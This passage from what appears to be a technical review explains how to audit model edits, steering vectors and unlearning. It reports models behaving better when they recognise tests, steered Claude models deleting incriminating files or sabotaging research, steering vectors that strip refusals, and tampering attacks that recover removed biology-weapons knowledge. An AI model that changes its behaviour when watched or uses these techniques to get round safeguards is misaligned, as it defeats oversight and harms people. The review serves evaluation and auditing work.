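Customers often fine-tune a model after its developer has corrected it. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) finds that edited facts survive fine-tuning less well than facts the model learned in its original training. Cheng and colleagues measured the loss of edits in 254 configurations of models, editors and fine-tuning methods, mostly using training data unrelated to the edits.

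How well edits survive later fine-tuning varies widely. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, full fine-tuning on common-sense questions lowered edit success only from 99.1% to 98.7%. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, success fell from 93% to 50% with LoRA and to 24% with full fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, some failed MEMIT edits began to work after full fine-tuning, perhaps because it removed conflicting edits.

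Fine-tuning can erase an edit without restoring the original answer. In one case, an edit changed an engraver's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered London. A customer who fine-tunes a corrected model therefore needs to test the corrected facts again.

It is similarly uncertain whether ordinary fine-tuning removes malicious edits. Cheng and colleagues suggest fine-tuning only the edited layers to remove unwanted edits more effectively. However, some figures in their supporting comparison don't match their main results, so the suggestion needs further testing.

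### Fine-tuning as a way to change facts

Studies of model editing have usually treated fine-tuning as a weak alternative that damages the rest of the model. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory as the Mirage paper, argues that earlier researchers had set it up badly. They trained the model on one fact until it was learned, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set repeatedly. Switching to that approach alone raised FT-M's reliability on 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama 3 8B from 75.3% to 99.7%.

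The new study also trained on several facts at a time and searched for the best place to edit each model. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, this was a single feed-forward matrix, the same kind that ROME edits. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, reached about 99% reliability after 3,000 edits on all nine combinations of model and dataset, without teacher forcing. On ZsRE with Llama 3, AlphaEdit reached 64.5% and MEMIT 26.2%. LocFT-BF barely changed general ability, which went from 57.3% before editing to 57.0%, and it took about 0.3 seconds per edit, while AlphaEdit and MEMIT took 10 seconds or more. In a 72-billion-parameter model, LocFT-BF reached 99.8% reliability after 100,000 edits and reduced general ability by about two points.

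These results also help explain Anand's, because free generation revealed a collapse that Anand's measure of edit success had missed. On Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit again destroyed general ability, and its reliability was 2.7% after 3,000 ZsRE edits.

The comparison has limits. LocFT-BF trains on all the facts repeatedly, while most competing methods edit them in sequence, and MEMIT is known to do better when it makes all its edits in one batch. LocFT-BF also handled some rewordings poorly. Its generalization score on CounterFact with Qwen2.5 was 11.8%, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT, although training on more varied examples can improve this. The main results include no score for unrelated facts. This omission matters because fine-tuning can preserve benchmark scores and still change how a model handles facts outside the training set, as happened with Anand's cautiously tuned LoRA.

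Weight edits and fine-tuning can both ruin a model if the settings are wrong, and the evidence gives little support for treating edits as precise and fine-tuning as disruptive. The order of FT-M's training examples affected its success more than many differences between editors did. A policy that requires full safety tests after fine-tuning but only a quick check after a weight edit would therefore need a justification beyond which method was used.

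### Finding an undeclared edit

The first check on a downloaded model is to compare its checksum with the one the original developer published. A match shows that the file is unchanged, but merely converting the file to another format or precision can cause a mismatch. If the checksums differ, subtracting the original weights helps narrow down the method used, as described earlier.

The difference between the old and new weights can also reveal which facts someone edited. In the earlier 2×2 ROME example, where C is the identity matrix, subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives [[−1, 0], [1, 0]], and both rows are multiples of the key, (1, 0). With any other C, multiplying the difference by C recovers the key's direction. The auditor can then run a list of names through the original model and check which ones produce a matching key.

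*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended this to MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The rank of the difference between the original and edited weights normally gives the number of edits in a batch, and matching keys then identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects on average. The auditor needs both sets of weights, the editing method and a list of candidates that includes the right names. A rough estimate of C is enough, and for MEMIT an estimate from 100 text samples gave nearly the best results. When only the two models' output probabilities were available, the share of subjects identified in batches of 100 edits fell to 43% to 96%.

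Comparing a model's weights before and after an edit can reveal the edit's subject, which helps auditors but creates a privacy risk. If a company edits out a person's phone number and both versions of the weights are public, the difference can identify that person, and the original model may still give the number. Sun and colleagues propose a defence that mixes unrelated subjects into the update. At moderate strength, it hid the real subjects while the edits kept working. A dishonest editor could use it too, although subtracting one set of weights from the other would still show that they had changed.

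An auditor without the original weights can try the methods in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. The tracing method trains part of a model on 600 known edits until it can output the new answer when given an edited matrix. For single rank-one edits in four models, it recovered the answer in 88.5% to 99.7% of cases, and in at least 85% for kinds of fact that weren't in its training data. If an edit had moved the Space Needle to Paris, the method would output "Paris" without being given the question that the edit concerned. But the 600 known edits were made to unedited copies of the same model, and an auditor who had such a copy could find the change by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's. Otherwise, the auditor would have to make the training edits on the suspect model itself, which may work less well.

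The reversal method needs neither training nor information about the edited fact. It splits the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and removes the largest few, because a ROME edit tends to dominate them. At the best setting for each model, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance, this restored the original next token for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. In Qwen2.5, about a quarter of the edits still worked after the reversal.

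| Check | Access needed | What it finds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file and a trusted checksum | Any change to the file | Practically certain, but gives no cause |
| Subtraction and key matching | Both sets of weights, the editing method, candidate names | The edited subjects | 93–100% of subjects |
| Tracing | The edited weights and 600 known edits | The new answer | 88.5–99.7% |
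| Reversal | The edited weights | The original answer | 63–94%, depending on the model |

Reversal can also give some indication of whether anyone has edited a matrix. When the researchers removed between 0 and 15 pieces of the matrix and ran the model on unrelated text, edited versions of GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different outputs per text, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 compared with 1.36. These are averages, and the researchers give no error rate for judging whether a single model has been edited.

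*Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) describes another trace, left by edits that rescale a row of weights. Storing the rescaled numbers in a 16-bit format rounds them a second time, which leaves regular gaps and peaks in how often each value occurs, much as in a JPEG saved twice at different settings. An auditor can look for this pattern without a reference copy. Harmless processing that rescales weights could leave it too, so an auditor who finds it should ask the developer for the record of changes before concluding that someone tampered with the model.

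## Checking a steering intervention, and reading safety tests run on a steered model

A weight edit usually has a target answer, such as "Paris", that a tester can look for. A steering vector usually targets a trait, and a model's score for a trait can rise for the wrong reason. Suppose a company adds a vector meant to stop its model from agreeing with users' mistakes, a habit called sycophancy. The model then endorses fewer false statements in tests. It may have become more truthful, or it may now contradict users even when they are right. If the test contains only false statements, the tester can't tell which has happened.

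The same problem affects safety tests in which evaluators steer the model themselves, usually to make it less likely to recognise the test. If the vector does something other than what its label suggests, the test does not measure what the evaluators intended.

### Controls for a steering test

The tester should try several steering strengths and record how many answers still make sense at each one. Garbled text contains no flattery or dangerous advice, so a vector that makes the model incoherent can look like a safety improvement.

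Random vectors show how much of the effect would come from any push of the same size. One is not enough, because random vectors differ in their effects, and the tester needs to see the spread. Equal length is also a poor match, since a model can react far more strongly in some directions than in others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, a procedure for auditing steering, instead match vectors by how much they disturb the model's predictions on neutral text:

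κ = average over neutral prompts of KL(p_original ‖ p_steered)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For scale, moving two equally likely words to 71% and 29% gives a divergence of about 0.1. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every vector until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only the neutral prompts for this, so they could not tune the strength to get a better result on sycophancy.

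Matching the average disturbance doesn't show which abilities suffered, so the tester also needs unrelated tasks, including refusal tests.

Testing on prompts from outside the set used to build the vector is just as important. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and others in which a vector worked on some inputs but weakened, failed or reversed on others. Luo and colleagues list later studies in which success varied between models and methods, and one in which it depended on which part of the texts the activations came from. An average can hide reversals, so the tester should also report the share of prompts on which the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

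The last control is a plain instruction in the prompt. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and others, compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. A language model graded each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Prompting beat every steering method tested, fine-tuning came second, and features from sparse autoencoders did poorly. Both models were small, so the ranking may differ for larger ones. A developer who reports that a vector works should also say whether one sentence in the system prompt works just as well, because the sentence is easier to inspect.

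### Whether the named concept explains the effect

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They built it in the usual way, from contrasting texts. Across 128 test questions, it raised the model's preference score for the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23. They then ran three kinds of comparison vectors, 320 of each, all matched for disturbance.

| Comparison vectors | How the researchers made them | Effect that 95% of them stayed below | Number that beat the real vector |
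|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the main directions | Mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomised | The same text pairs, with the two texts swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Researchers who used only the first kind would have reported success. Yet random vectors, which have nothing to do with sycophancy, produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. The real vector also narrowly failed the test against sign-randomised vectors that the researchers had set in advance. Its corrected p-value was 0.016, and the test required less than 0.01.

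The sign-randomised control often preserves the vector's meaning, which is the one part of its construction it is supposed to remove. Suppose four text pairs give the differences (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2), (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), whose average is (1, 0). Swapping the texts in the third pair changes the average to (0.5, −0.05). This vector points in almost exactly the same direction as the original, and although it is about half as long, the tester then scales it up to match the others. Using more pairs doesn't reliably solve this, because the shuffled vector's overlap with the original and its length shrink together.

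In the experiment, a quarter of the sign-randomised vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. All four that outperformed the real vector had cosines above 0.8. They were near copies of it, so their better results are weak evidence against it. Luo and colleagues keep the negative verdict because they had fixed the rule beforehand, but they recommend publishing these cosines so that readers can see what a control removed and left in.

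Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector, which point in a clearly different direction, achieved 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 achieved 85%. Direction does matter, since reversing the real vector moved the score by −3.90. But a developer could have found one of many other vectors, labelled it "anti-sycophancy" and reported a similar result. The experiment supports the claim that this vector reduces sycophancy on these questions better than random ones do, but not that it isolates the model's concept of sycophancy. This part of the analysis covers one trait at one layer of one model, and the researchers planned it only after seeing the main results.

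Luo and colleagues used a simpler check that revealed more about what the vector did. For each of 64 science facts, they wrote one prompt from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They tested vectors in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two scoring methods each. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the vector improved the score when the user was wrong. In three, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like general disagreement than truthfulness.

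The results also depended on the measure. When three people rated the models' written answers, steering made DeepSeek give mistaken users the correct facts 17 percentage points more often. For Qwen, the rise was under 2 points and could easily have been chance, even though its multiple-choice scores had improved. The language model chosen as an automatic grader agreed too poorly with the human raters to meet the study's accuracy requirement. A developer who uses a language model to grade a steered model should check a sample of the grades by hand.

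A steering vector can pass the full test. One that made models continue English text in French passed it in both Qwen and DeepSeek. However, a small departure from the test's statistical assumptions would have overturned both results. French text is also much easier to define than an honest answer.

### Steering that weakens refusals

Cao and colleagues made steering vectors that show what can go unnoticed when nobody tests outside the intended task. They fine-tuned six models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, made a vector by comparing each fine-tuned model with its original, and added that vector to the original. They then gave the steered models harmful requests from two standard test sets, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, which cover subjects such as fraud and disinformation. The table shows the percentage of all requests that received an answer GPT-4o-mini judged both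 harmful and coherent.

| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
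| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

In every model, steering did more damage than the fine-tuning the vector came from. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less stray programming content, so they were less obviously from a coding experiment. In Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rates.

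Testing one strength would have been misleading. In a separate series on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate on StrongREJECT was 0.3% at strength 1, 37.4% at 2.5 and 0% at 5. Only 4 of 313 answers were coherent at strength 5, so the rate fell because the model had stopped working, not because it had become safe again. A developer who tested only strengths 1 and 5 would have reported almost no harm.

As a control, Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3.5-27B with secure code. Steering with the resulting vector produced no harmful answers to 613 requests, so the result doesn't hold for every vector. Strangely, the copy fine-tuned on secure code did give harmful answers, to 9.9% of requests in one set and 15% in the other. The control is also weakened because the researchers applied both vectors at strength 3 without scaling them to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have changed the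 model's activations less. Testing random vectors of equal length would help settle this, particularly since Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which random vectors weakened refusals.

They call the effect emergent misalignment, but both test sets consist of direct harmful requests. In the original research on emergent misalignment, models could still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to open questions. The experiment therefore shows a broad loss of refusals, but not whether steering also changes how a model behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful. The exact rates are also uncertain. For Qwen3.5-27B, the same strength and layers gave 23.3% on StrongREJECT in the main comparison and 33.6% in a comparison of layers.

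Even with these limits, the results make it hard to justify exempting steering from re-testing just because the weights stay the same. Safety results for the six unsteered models would have been badly wrong for the steered versions. A developer who would never use a vector taken from insecure code still can't assume that a vector made for an ordinary purpose is harmless. Cao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xiong and others in which vectors meant to reduce needless refusals, or to make a model answer in a format such as JSON, made jailbreaks more successful. Every vector that reaches users therefore needs at least a refusal test at the strengths used in deployment. Cao and colleagues similarly conclude that safety evaluations should cover deployed steering as well as the weights.

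### Why evaluators steer models during safety tests

A safety test is useful only if the model would behave similarly outside it, and recent models often recognise tests. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model identified them as tests so often that Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to be representative (quoted on Simon Willison's blog).

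Evaluators can count how often a model mentions being in a test, but this gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11% in version 4.5 to 2.3% in version 4.6. When the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had been in a test, the rate of correct identification rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. A reader who saw only the rates of spontaneous mentions would conclude that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

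One response is to make the tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to simulate work in an AI company. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could barely distinguish the simulation from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. Scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research were still easier to recognise as tests, because the task itself was suspicious, and a more realistic setting can't fully hide that. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of four models, but list evaluation awareness among the reasons for caution about that result.

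An evaluator can also respond by steering the model. The evaluator finds directions in the activations that seem to represent "this is a test", pushes the activations the opposite way, and reruns the same scenarios. If the model now misbehaves where it didn't before, recognising the test may have been suppressing the misbehaviour.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such an experiment. The researchers used 14 vectors. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They applied each vector in reverse at every token and compared the results with those of the unsteered model and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

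| Scenarios | Unsteered Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Unsteered Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chances to misbehave, such as deleting evidence | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

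In the first set, every vector reduced mentions of testing, but most produced misaligned actions in 1–5% of cases or in none. The researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen features of the same size as the ten selected ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 trials. This is good evidence that the selected features did more than disturb the model.

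The random features are not an equal-sized control for the four prompt-based vectors, because Anthropic standardised the length of the features but not of those vectors. The highest rate was also picked from 14 noisy results, which tends to exaggerate the true rate. Each result came from 100 prompts, and 8 or 9 in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 16%. The researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error and left out answers that a classifier had marked as garbled.

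In one example, the steered model finished its routine work and then deleted incriminating files without visibly deliberating about whether it should. Anthropic notes that such unreflective behaviour is unusual in natural cases of misalignment. The vector may have removed the model's awareness of the test or damaged its reasoning. Some vectors may also have combined evaluation awareness with something like ethical caution, although Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct.

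A second experiment used 50 longer simulated conversations in which another AI model played the users and tried to find bad behaviour. Suppressing some of the vectors increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. Most of the increase came from complying with harmful instructions, and the steered model did not pursue harmful goals of its own. None of the steered versions behaved worse on average than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that the model has also improved for other reasons. The same steering produced more misbehaviour in an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 than in the final version, which supports the second conclusion.

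Anthropic included a similar experiment in its card for Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, it reported "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). In spring 2026, it found a slight worsening in Claude Mythos Preview and a larger rise in deception in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than previous models and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. These reports don't form a reliable trend because the models, scenarios and vectors changed between them.

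By September 2026 the method had also changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into descriptions in words. In one long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the descriptions referred to a "reward-model scoring example", although neither the user nor the model had mentioned grading. The model behaved well in that conversation. In other cases, the descriptions suggested that the model took a scenario for a fake test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. Awareness of a test therefore doesn't always improve behaviour, and suppressing that awareness could in principle make some results look better. The card's section on model internals doesn't report rates with and without steering, so it can't extend the earlier comparison. Most of the transcripts came from an early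 snapshot, and Anthropic had selected them because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning.

### What the vectors may be changing instead

If steering reveals misbehaviour, one explanation is that the model was scheming, or hiding its real aims while it thought someone was watching. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model may instead behave as it expects researchers to want, and behave differently when the signs of a researcher's presence change.

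Baek and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model programming questions with a passage written in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user, and told it to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) if it suspected a test. They measured evaluation awareness by how accurately the type hints separated the two styles. They then steered the model with features related to sycophancy, such as how someone will rate an answer, and with features related to scheming, such as the risk of getting caught. Both kinds increased evaluation awareness by similar amounts.

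Baek and colleagues compared the steered models with the unsteered one, and steering random features might have had some of the same effect. They chose the features using only five prompts for each group, and some of the steered models wrote too much invalid code to score. They don't claim to have ruled out scheming, but their result means that we can't infer the model's motive from a change in behaviour after steering. Anthropic makes the compatible point that recognising a test might just remind Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles.

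Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on a model whose recognition of tests they could observe. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried to reduce the symbol's frequency by steering towards "deployment" and by adding a sentence to the system prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers with the symbol on five of the 14 datasets they compared.

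| Dataset | No added sentence | "Deployment" sentence | "Not an evaluation" sentence | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

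Donnelly and colleagues conclude that vectors do worse than prompts, but this depends on the prompt. The vector was more effective than the "deployment" sentence on all 14 datasets. It was much less effective than the "not an evaluation" sentence mainly where the questions looked most like an exam. Training may also have favoured prompts, because the model learned the meaning of the symbol from documents that described evaluation in words. Telling an ordinary model that it is not being tested may be less effective. Baek and colleagues found that models whose system prompt said they were in real use still classified 15% to 55% of interactions as evaluations.

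The MMLU row is a reason for caution about steered safety tests, because a vector can reduce a sign of awareness and still leave most of the awareness in place. Tools that read activations might help evaluators check how much remains, but none of the three kinds that Donnelly and colleagues tried could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. The best version of each had a median AUC between 0.63 and 0.72 (0.5 is guessing) across four datasets. Donnelly and colleagues did not test the natural language autoencoder that Anthropic uses.

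### What a steered result is evidence of

If the vector is part of the product, a test with the vector on is a test of the deployed model, and the relevance of any unsteered result needs explaining. If the evaluator adds the vector only for the test, the result directly describes a variant that nobody releases. When the same vector is added at every token, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, that variant is in effect a model with slightly different bias terms.

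To infer something about the deployed model from the steered one, an evaluator also has to assume that the vector removed the model's awareness of the test and changed nothing else relevant. Suppose an unsteered model recognises every test and never misbehaves. With steering, it fails to recognise 60% of the tests and misbehaves in 8% of all tests. If it misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise the test, its rate in those cases is 8/60, or about 13%. If random vectors of the same strength cause misbehaviour in 3% of tests, the evaluator might subtract that first, which gives 5/60, or about 8%. If the whole 8% comes from damaged reasoning, the unsteered model's rate could be zero even when it doesn't know it is being tested.

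The steered rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the deployed model's behaviour. It would be an upper bound only if steering removed all awareness of being tested and any side effects could only make behaviour worse. For it to be a lower bound, steering would have to have no harmful side effects, and the remaining awareness would have to still improve behaviour. Evaluators can rarely show that either set of conditions holds. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports a narrower conclusion that the unsteered 0% depended partly on features connected with recognising tests, so it should not be used alone to estimate behaviour outside tests.

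Finding no misbehaviour under steering has similar limits. Sonnet 4.5 committed no financial crimes when steered, which is reassuring, but without steering it had mentioned being tested in only 10% of those scenarios, so there was less visible awareness to remove. The scenarios are also much more extreme than most real use, so none of these percentages estimates how often users will encounter misbehaviour.

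A developer deciding whether old safety results still hold after a change can learn the most by applying the same steering to both versions of the model and comparing the results. Suppose both versions misbehave in 0% of unsteered tests, but under the same steering the old one misbehaves in 2% and the new one in 9%. That difference deserves investigation, and it didn't show up in the unsteered tests. The evaluator may need to rebuild the steering vector for the new version, and has to run the random controls on both.

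### What a report should disclose

A safety report should first make clear whether the vector is in the product or only in the test, because users can't always tell. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would have safeguards against certain uses in frontier AI development, and that these would be invisible to users and might include steering vectors. Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after heavy criticism, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records that an earlier version described the safeguards' initial form. If Anthropic had kept hidden steering, outside researchers testing Fable 5 could not have known whether a poor answer came from the model or the vector.

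Evaluators should report the steered and unsteered results side by side, as both counts and percentages, for every vector they tried. The worst vector alone exaggerates the problem, and an average can hide it. They should also give the results for random vectors, explain how they matched the strength of those vectors to that of the real ones, and state how many garbled answers they left out. If they report that steering reduced evaluation awareness, they should explain how they measured it, because a model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them. They need to identify the model snapshot too, since Sonnet 4.5's earlier and final snapshots reacted differently to the same steering.

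Public reports should leave out the vector files, because a vector that makes a model misbehave in a test can do the same to a downloaded copy. An auditor should receive the files privately, with the rest of the steering record and the test prompts, to rerun the experiment with new random vectors.

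## Checking that unlearning removed a capability

A developer can switch off a steering vector and see the original behaviour return, but ordinary use of a model after unlearning doesn't reveal whether the unwanted knowledge is gone or is still in the weights and just not elicited by questions. A developer who says that unlearning removed knowledge of dangerous biology may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

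| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The model no longer shows the knowledge when someone asks for it | Low scores on questions about the topic, in several formats and under attempts to get round refusals |
| Durability | Nobody can easily bring the knowledge back | Low scores after further training and other changes to the weights and activations |
| Equivalence | The model matches one that never saw the forget set | A comparison with a retrained model, and a record of the data and procedure |

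A developer can establish one claim without establishing another. Training a model to answer "I don't know" to every biology question satisfies the suppression claim, but a little further training may undo the suppression. Retraining a model without the forget set satisfies the equivalence claim, even if the model learns the same facts from other texts.

### What a low WMDP score shows

Researchers usually test the suppression claim with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes a first version with 4,157 four-option questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, so people can use them without learning how to make a weapon. The developers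 held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public set is a reasonable proxy.

CUT, the early version of RMU, lowered Zephyr 7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity. Random guessing would score 25% on either test. Its score on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

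These scores support only the claim that the capability is suppressed. The test records which of four letters the model assigns the highest probability, and a model that always chose "A" would score about 25% regardless of its knowledge. After RMU, a score near chance could mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the later layers can no longer use it.

*The WMDP Benchmark* draws a stronger conclusion from two further tests. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts also failed after 2,500 steps, though it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. But the search used only one question from each subject, and a classifier that reads activations can miss information in the weights. Other researchers later retrained the Zephyr model that the benchmark's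 developers had published with RMU applied, and it regained most of the lost accuracy.

A model's score can also be too high for reasons unrelated to biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. If the score falls after unlearning, part of the fall could therefore come from the model losing a test-taking trick. They made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone, and the other scores each answer separately, without showing the model the list of options.

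Researchers still compare new unlearning methods on this benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that its method left two models with lower biology and cybersecurity scores than RMU did, and slightly higher MMLU scores. These results are evidence of better suppression, but they don't show that the new method's effect would last longer.

### Testing for hidden knowledge

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the knowledge returns, but the extra training may teach the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Any accuracy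 above chance on those 157 questions had to come from information still in the weights.

They summarised the result as a ratio:

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one scores 63%, the recovery rate is 90%. Guessing alone would score 25%, which gives a recovery rate of about 36% (25/70), so the target is not zero.

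Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, mainly in Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. On the historical dates, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten answers when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%.

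The results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above guessing. Facts added by fine-tuning may be learned more shallowly and be easier to remove. Many unlearning studies teach a model invented facts and then remove them, so their results may overstate how well the same methods remove knowledge learned in pre-training.

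A high recovery rate is strong evidence that a method only hid the knowledge, but a low rate is weaker evidence of removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one way of hiding facts. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

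### Tampering tests on 65 models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct, saving eight versions of the model from each method. They added one published model, for a total of 65, then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six "tampering" attacks that change the weights or activations.

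The table shows the best version from each method. The WMDP columns give the percentage of correct biology answers, and the last column is a conversation score out of 10.

| Method | WMDP after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
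| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Tampering raised the score of representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, by 40 points, while the best prompt attack raised it by only two, so the method looks excellent when tested only with prompts. TAR was the most resistant method, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble producing fluent text.

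Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Che and colleagues didn't separate the facts as Deeb and Roger had, so the training could have taught the model some biology, but so few examples could hardly teach it enough to explain gains of 30 or 40 points.

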